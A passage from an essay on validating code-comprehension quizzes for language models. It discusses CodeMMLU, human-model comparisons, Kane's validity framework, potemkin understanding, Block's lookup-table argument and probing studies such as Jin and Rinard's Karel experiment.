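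They may be right, but the preference for "no" could also explain the result. A model that rejects most outputs will usually answer correctly when the output is wrong and often fail when it is right. A predictor that can tell whether the output is right can therefore predict whether the model will succeed. The small model could learn to do this, but measures like program length contain almost no information about whether an output is right. However, in the output-prediction test by Mohammadi Esfahani and colleagues, both models did much worse on complex functions.

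Writing code is less like a quiz. CodeMMLU's code-completion questions are multiple-choice versions of HumanEval problems, so Nguyen Manh and colleagues compared writing code with answering the quiz on the same problems. They found that a model that could write a working solution to a problem often failed to choose the correct one from four options, and sometimes a model chose the correct solution but could not write one. The table shows four of the models, all now old. For the quiz, it gives each model's accuracy when the correct answer is at the letter where the model scores lowest and at the letter where it scores highest, and the average over all four letters.

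| Model | Wrote a working solution | Quiz, worst letter | Quiz, best letter | Quiz, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phind-CodeLlama-34B | 72% | 6% | 91% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 56% | 1% | 82% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 43% | 39% | 74% | 55% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 40% | 23% | 74% | 58% |

Nguyen Manh and colleagues think code-writing tests can overestimate understanding. HumanEval's solutions are public, so a model may reproduce one from memory without being able to explain why a slightly different program fails. In that case, asking the model to pick out the correct program from nearly correct ones would test understanding better.

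Alternatively, the quiz format may add so much noise that it hides how well the models understand code. The table supports this for these four models. Their success at writing code ranges from 40% to 72%, but their average quiz scores are all between 54% and 58%. Moving the right answer to another letter changed Phind-CodeLlama's score by 85 points, although its understanding of the programs can't have changed. Memorisation also doesn't explain the failures very well, because the right option in the quiz is HumanEval's published solution. A model that had memorised it should have had an advantage in the quiz too.

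Stronger models depend less on the order of the options, so a mismatch between their quiz answers and the code they write would be better evidence of weak understanding. The evaluator could ask each question in several orders, keep only the problems on which the model always chooses the same option wherever it appears, and compare its answers on those problems with the code it writes. If the model consistently rejects a correct program similar to one it can write, the quiz format is no longer a good explanation for the mismatch.

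Two models with nearly the same score on a practical test may have different strengths. Mächtle and colleagues looked at two open systems that had solved 234 and 230 of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, and found that only 175 problems were solved by both. A study of whether a quiz predicts practical success should therefore compare results on the same pieces of code, because the totals could be similar even if many of the individual results differ.

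### Comparing models with human readers

If models and people find the same code hard, a model's quiz score might mean roughly what a person's does. Rong and colleagues tested this with questions from an earlier study, in which 63 students and professional developers read pieces of Java code, said whether they understood each one, and answered three multiple-choice questions about it. The participants said they understood the code in 69.5% of 444 cases, but answered at least half of the questions correctly in only 50.2%.

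Nine models then took the same quiz, and the researchers counted each model's most common answer to each question. As with the participants, a model "understood" a piece of code if it got at least half of the questions right. The researchers measured agreement mainly with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × both understood / (2 × both understood + only the model understood + only the person understood)

The F1 formula excludes cases in which neither understood the code, so F1 can be high even if a model understands everything. The table compares GPT-4o with a rule that assumes all code is understandable. The rule's figures follow from the paper's results for models that rated everything as understood.

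| Human readers | GPT-4o | Assuming everyone understands everything |
|---|---|---|
| All | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| Undergraduates | 60.0% | 59.2% |
| Master's students | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| PhD students | 72.0% | 76.9% |
| Professionals | 87.4% | 86.4% |

Rong and colleagues conclude that models' understanding agrees most closely with that of professional developers. However, the simple rule of assuming that everyone understands the code shows the same pattern, because professionals understood it in about 76% of cases and undergraduates in about 42%. On a second measure, how well the models' quiz results separate code that people understood from code they didn't, the models scored between 47% and 59%, where 50% is chance.

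The researchers accept that this separation is weak for the readers as a whole, and attribute the weakness to mixing people with different levels of experience. They found a clearer separation for professionals when they compared models' written summaries with a reference summary. The best result was 0.71, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But they report each model's result at its most favourable cut-off, which makes the agreement look better than it would be on new code.

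The researchers also checked the quiz against the summaries. They counted code as understood if a model's 25 test summaries of it were similar enough to one another. For GPT-4o, the summaries and the quiz agreed with an F1 of 95.5%. But GPT-4o passed the quiz on about 95% of the cases, so always predicting a pass would score about 98%, and the 95.5% is therefore not strong support for the quiz. The researchers also point out that summaries can be consistent but wrong.

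Comparing individual answers would be more informative than comparing overall scores. If models choose the same wrong answer as people who misread a loop, they may be making the same mistake. If models fail on questions that almost all people get right, equal scores don't mean the same thing for a person and a model. The questions would have to be hard enough for both groups to make mistakes, and three questions per piece of code are probably too few.

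## From accuracy to understanding: the argument and its objections

Concluding from a quiz score that a model understands a program requires several assumptions. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, describes how educational testers can examine such assumptions. They write down every step from the score to the conclusion, which Kane calls the interpretive argument, and then collect evidence for and against each step, especially those that look weakest. This evidence makes up the validity argument. According to *Comparison of Two Approaches to Interpretive Use Arguments*, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* recommend this approach.

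Kane warns that without such a plan, researchers tend to collect whatever evidence is easiest to get. He retells a joke about a pilot who has lost the radio and compass but tells the passengers that, with a strong tail wind, they are making excellent time. Similarly, if models can answer a quiz without the code, adding a hundred more such questions would make the quiz longer without making it a better measure of understanding.

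### Five assumptions

For a code quiz, the step from accuracy to understanding needs all of these assumptions:

| Assumption | What supports it | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| The keys are right | Experts who haven't seen the keys give the same answers, or running the program confirms them | The code contradicts the key |
| The model chose the keys because of the code | The score falls towards chance without the code, and answers change when an edit changes the right answer | The model scores almost as well without the code, or repeats the old answer after the edit |
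| The questions represent what there is to know about the program | They cover a list of what a maintainer must know, written before the questions | Important topics are missing |
| The ability holds for new questions and tasks | The model does as well on unseen questions, and can explain, repair or change the program | The score drops when someone rewords the questions, or the model fails at practical work |
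| That ability is what "understanding" means | Philosophical argument | A convincing case of something that has the ability but understands nothing |

The weakest assumption in the L8WAIT study is that the answers came from the code, because models scored 75% without seeing it. Running models on the answer options alone would therefore test the study's conclusion better than having a third expert check the answer keys.

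### Construct validity

Psychologists call an abstract quality that a test is supposed to measure, such as understanding, a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about that quality. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, list several aspects of it, most of which apply directly to code quizzes:

- Content validity concerns whether the tasks cover every important part of the construct.
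- Ecological validity concerns how closely the test resembles real work. Choosing between four options about a program doesn't resemble it much.
- Predictive validity concerns whether scores forecast later performance, such as which model will make fewer mistakes when it changes the program.
- Convergent validity means that scores agree with other tests of the same ability, such as output prediction.
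- Discriminant validity means that scores don't agree equally well with tests of something else. If a code quiz ranks models exactly as a general-knowledge quiz does, it may be measuring general knowledge.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. These figures are approximate because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

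The definition of code comprehension is contested, and even researchers who ran experiments on human programmers never agreed on one. Bean and colleagues recommend that researchers state the definition they use and measure its parts separately. A code quiz could report separate scores for the purpose of the program, its output and the effects of changes. A model's mistakes on unusual inputs would then be visible even if it is good at recognising what code is for.

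The review also discusses GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, as a worked example. Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid for school maths but want more clarity when people use it to draw conclusions about logical reasoning. Readers of the L8WAIT quiz results could similarly overreach by drawing conclusions about legacy code in general from 37 questions about one module.

### From the questions asked to the work ahead

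An average score can hide a gap in what a model knows. In *RepoProbe*, where a model must cover every point on a checklist to get full marks, average scores were similar across kinds of question. But complete answers were rarest for questions about business logic, the rules the software applies for the organisation using it. Those questions require a model to connect causes and effects across several parts of a project. They may also be the most important ones for an agency replacing an old benefits system.

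Practical tasks also tend to require several facts. Suppose a model is right about 90% of the facts about a program, and its mistakes are independent. If a change to the program depends on five facts, the model will have all five right only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A model that scores 90% on a quiz can therefore fail often at maintenance, even if it got every answer by reading the code.

Rewording a question changes less than setting a new task, but it can still lower a score. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on reworded questions from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, and their scores fell by an average of 7.0 percentage points, and by almost 20 in law and ethics. Familiarity with the original wording is a likely cause, since MMLU has been public for years, but some of the reworded questions may have been harder to follow. A new code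 quiz avoids familiar wording, though the program itself may still be familiar to the model.

An evaluator can test how far a model's ability extends beyond the quiz by giving it tasks that are progressively less like it. The model could first answer reworded questions, then new questions about the same program, then questions about a similar program, and finally repair or change a program. If it does well in the first two stages but poorly in the third, the evaluator has good evidence that it can answer questions about the first program, but not about programs of that kind.

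### Potemkin understanding

Examiners also judge a person's understanding of a whole subject from answers to a few questions, and this usually works. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that it works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. If language models can misunderstand in other ways, a test that is reliable for people may be unreliable for models.

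The `wait_time` function, which shortens the wait for a priority above 3 and doubles it for a queue above 10, illustrates the idea. Suppose that people who misread it always make one of four mistakes: they miss the first condition, miss the second, apply the two in the wrong order, or take "above" to mean "at least". Two correct answers are then enough to show that a reader understands the function. For priority 4 and queue 12, the right answer is 4, and the only people who get it right despite misreading the function are those who make the "at least" mistake. For priority 3 and queue 10, the right answer is 5, but those people will say 4.

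A model might pass both and still go wrong whenever the queue is above 1,000 or the variables have unusual names. No person would misread the function that way, so no teacher would think to test for it.

Mancoridis and colleagues state this formally for concepts. An interpretation is a function f that labels every possible statement or example of a concept as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. Let F be the set of all interpretations that people actually hold. A keystone set S is a smallest set of questions for which

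if f is in F, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A model may have an interpretation outside F. If it answers every question in S correctly but its interpretation differs from f* elsewhere, it has what the researchers call potemkin understanding, after the villages that were only façades. Human exams are certain to work for models only if models misunderstand in the same ways people do.

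To look for such cases, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They treated a correct definition as the keystone, assuming that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what one is. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. The table shows the potemkin rate, which the researchers doubled for classification so that 1 means random guessing.

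| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Produce an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

They also asked each model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation to classify what it had written. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before they answer, did so in about 2%.

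In a further test, models wrote new questions on concepts from MMLU, answered them, and judged whether the answers were right. The researchers measured these judgments as wrong 31% of the time, which they report as a potemkin rate of 0.62. They consider this rate a lower bound because their measure misses cases in which a model gives a wrong answer and then approves it.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so giving a correct definition doesn't reliably show understanding even in people. It also objects that the study has no human scores for comparison, and that doubling the rates makes them look worse. The first two objections are strong. Without human scores, nobody knows how unusual the models' pattern of answers is. The third is only partly right, because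 the post halves all three rates in the table, but the paper says it doubled only the classification rate.

Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated the objection about definitions. In a further analysis, they required a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept. Models that met this requirement did only modestly better on other examples. Even if people also define concepts better than they apply them, a good definition from these models was weak evidence that they could use the concept. This matters for a quiz made up of questions about purpose and terminology.

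All seven models are now old, but newer research still finds such gaps. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models that can state what a person in a story knows can also use this to predict or judge the person's behaviour. Accuracy was 21.0 to 71.9 points lower on one benchmark when models had to apply the knowledge, but the difference was at most 8.5 points on another. Giving models worked examples closed part of the gap. Because the gap depends so much on the test and the prompt, a fixed inability to apply knowledge would not explain it very well.

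### Whether models misread code as people do

In Savelka and colleagues' example, ChatGPT explained a program correctly and then chose the wrong output, which looks like potemkin understanding of code. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) made a more systematic comparison in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*. They gave models 20 short functions whose output 50 computer science students had already tried to predict. Each function also came in versions that were harder to read but did the same thing.

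Some of the tasks that were hard for students were also hard for models trained to reason. For other models, the correlation with student difficulty was close to zero, but these models answered only about 9% to 23% of the questions correctly. When a model fails nearly every question, its results can't show which tasks are harder for it.

With misleading names, the most experienced students' accuracy rose from 40% to 56%, while that of the best model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, fell from 64% to 52%. Le and colleagues suggest that experts rely less on names. That is plausible, but these "experts" were a small group of undergraduates who reported more experience. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the leading systems of late 2026.

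In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) used larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They took definitions from an international standard for software terms and made false versions by removing a phrase or replacing key words. Most models detected the false definitions well but also rejected many true ones, although the researchers had expected them to accept the true definitions and miss the subtle errors. Claude Opus 4.6 instead tended to notice problems in a false definition but accept it anyway.

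This may reflect a habit of finding fault more than a failure to understand the terms. The prompt asked whether a "technical definition" was correct but, as printed, had no separate place for the term being defined. If the models saw only the definition, rejecting a vague one would have been reasonable. The same habit could distort the results of a code quiz that asks whether statements about a program are true.

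### Right answers from a lookup table

Even a perfect test of ability would leave open whether the ability amounts to understanding. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) describes a machine that can hold any conversation of up to an hour. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation that someone could type in that time. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. Its replies are always sensible, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers did all the thinking.

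A similar machine could store the right answer to every quiz question about every program up to a certain length. It would score 100% without working through any of the code. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about.

He argues that only certain kinds of processing rule out intelligence, so a machine could be intelligent without thinking as people do. If Martians turned out to be our equals in conversation and science but had very different minds, he says, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He compares his machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that the man's brilliant moves aren't evidence of his own skill.

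Block quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett for the opposing view that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker of a language, we could credit it with knowing the language as rightly as we do a person, whatever its mechanism. By this standard, a model understands unfamiliar programs if it can reliably predict, explain and change their behaviour.

Others have attacked Block's example directly. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's use of language is at fault, not its internal processes, so behaviour still determines whether a machine is intelligent. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) defends such tests by arguing that no memorising machine could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

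A little arithmetic shows why memorisation is a serious worry for a fixed quiz but less so for a test with altered code. A model can easily store the answers to 40 questions. The `wait_time` function contains five numbers that an evaluator could change. If each can take any of 100 values, and the evaluator can then ask about 100 priorities and 100 queue lengths, the number of possible questions is

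100⁵ × 100 × 100 = 10¹⁴

One small function can give rise to a hundred trillion questions, or a hundred for every parameter of a trillion-parameter model. A model that does well on a random sample of them must be working out the answers by some general rule.

This doesn't refute Block's argument, because Block only claims that such a machine is possible in principle. The argument shows that right answers don't logically guarantee understanding, but they can still be good evidence of it in a system that couldn't store the table. People can still disagree about whether working out answers by a general rule is enough for understanding, and no quiz will settle that disagreement.

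In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell says that people can trust a model only if it reaches right answers for the right reasons. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI finds it more productive to discuss what models can do. Bubeck's attitude is reasonable for code that a programmer can test thoroughly. Mitchell's concern matters more when a model explains an old program that nobody can check, because a model that relied on a familiar pattern may fail where the program departs from it.

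### Evidence from inside a model

Researchers can read a model's written reasoning to check whether it answered for the right reasons, but the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment in which replacing correct reasoning steps with wrong or irrelevant ones did not make a model worse at a formal reasoning task. Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes internally.

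In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a small model on programs in Karel, a teaching language. The programs move a robot around a grid of 64 squares with five commands, such as turning left or moving forward. Each training example showed five grids before and after a program ran, followed by the program. The examples never showed where the robot was while the program was running.

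After training, the model wrote correct programs for 92.4% of new sets of grids. As it wrote, Jin and Rinard recorded its internal numbers after each command. They then trained probes, small separate programs, to work out from these numbers which way the robot was facing, how far it had moved and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The simplest probe scored 63%, an intermediate one 79% and the most powerful 82%.

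The model might have stored only a list of commands, from which the probes learned to calculate the robot's position themselves. To test this, the researchers gave the commands new meanings, so that "turn right", for example, meant "move forward". They worked out where the robot would be under these rules and trained new probes to predict its position from the same internal numbers. A list of commands should be equally useful under either set of rules, but the intermediate probe's score fell from 79% to 67%, and the most powerful probe's from 82% to 76%. The model's internal numbers therefore seem to contain information about what the program does, beyond the commands themselves.

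This is good evidence against the claim that training on text can't give a model any representation of how programs behave, but it is much too weak to show that a commercial model understands a mainframe module. The Karel model had only 350 million parameters, its programs had no conditions or loops, and it wrote programs rather than answering questions about them. The probes were also often wrong.

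Finding the information also doesn't prove that the model uses it. Jin and Rinard mention earlier research on the board game Othello that tested this by changing a model's internal record of the board. The model's next moves fitted the changed position. A similar experiment on code could test whether changing the recorded value of a variable makes the model's answer change to match.

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) also argues that models process meaning, based on tasks in invented languages. But the older Llama-3-70B had difficulty with these tasks despite high benchmark scores, and the paper concludes that comparing a model's output with an answer key is not enough. Someone can therefore believe that models understand a good deal and still doubt that a quiz score measures that understanding.

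### How much to claim

An evaluator can avoid much of this difficulty by claiming less. The same results can support claims of very different strength:

| Claim | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One condition beats another on the same quiz | Models score higher on L8WAIT with comments than without | The same questions and settings, and a difference too large to be luck |
| A model can answer questions of this kind | It can answer most expert questions about uncommented assembler | Right keys, and new questions and programs typical of that kind |
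| A model understands the program | It knows what L8WAIT does and why | All five assumptions |

Comparing scores between two conditions is fairly safe even if a few answer keys are wrong, because a wrong key usually lowers the model's score equally in both. An exception would be a key that an expert copied from a false comment. Models would then gain a mark for giving the answer in the comment, and comments would seem to help more than they do.

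An evaluator can claim that a model can answer questions of a certain kind without showing that the answers came from the code. A company that wants help with a popular open-source project may not care whether the model read the project or remembered it, but the difference matters a great deal if the company wants help with its own private code.

Sabetto and colleagues' results mainly support the claim that comments raise scores on this quiz. They only weakly support a claim about assembler programs in general, because they come from one module. The basketball summaries count against the claim that language models understand code, at least when the comments are false.

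The word "understanding" can make a result seem stronger than it is. According to Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned in 1976 about researchers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it did some of the work of understanding. If a quiz were renamed the same way, researchers who reported that a model scored 84 on "G0034" would clearly still have to explain what the score has to do with understanding.

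### Why a low score is ambiguous

A low score doesn't prove that a model failed to understand the program. Block distinguishes between having a capacity and being disposed to use it. A person who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid may still be capable of an intelligent answer. Similarly, a model may be able to follow a program but lose marks because the answer key is wrong, the prompt cut off part of the file, or the grading script misread its reply. Bean and colleagues also found that 21.1% of benchmarks require structured answers, a format that can itself be difficult for models.

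The pattern of mistakes often helps to identify the cause. If the model answers correctly when the options are removed, the quiz format probably caused the mistakes. If it fails mainly on questions about the end of a long file, the evaluator should first check that the model received the whole file. If it repeatedly says that `wait_time` returns 4 for priority 3 and queue 10, however the options are ordered and even without options, it is probably reading "above" as "at least". That is a real misunderstanding of the code, and a programmer can use it to predict which other inputs the model will get wrong.
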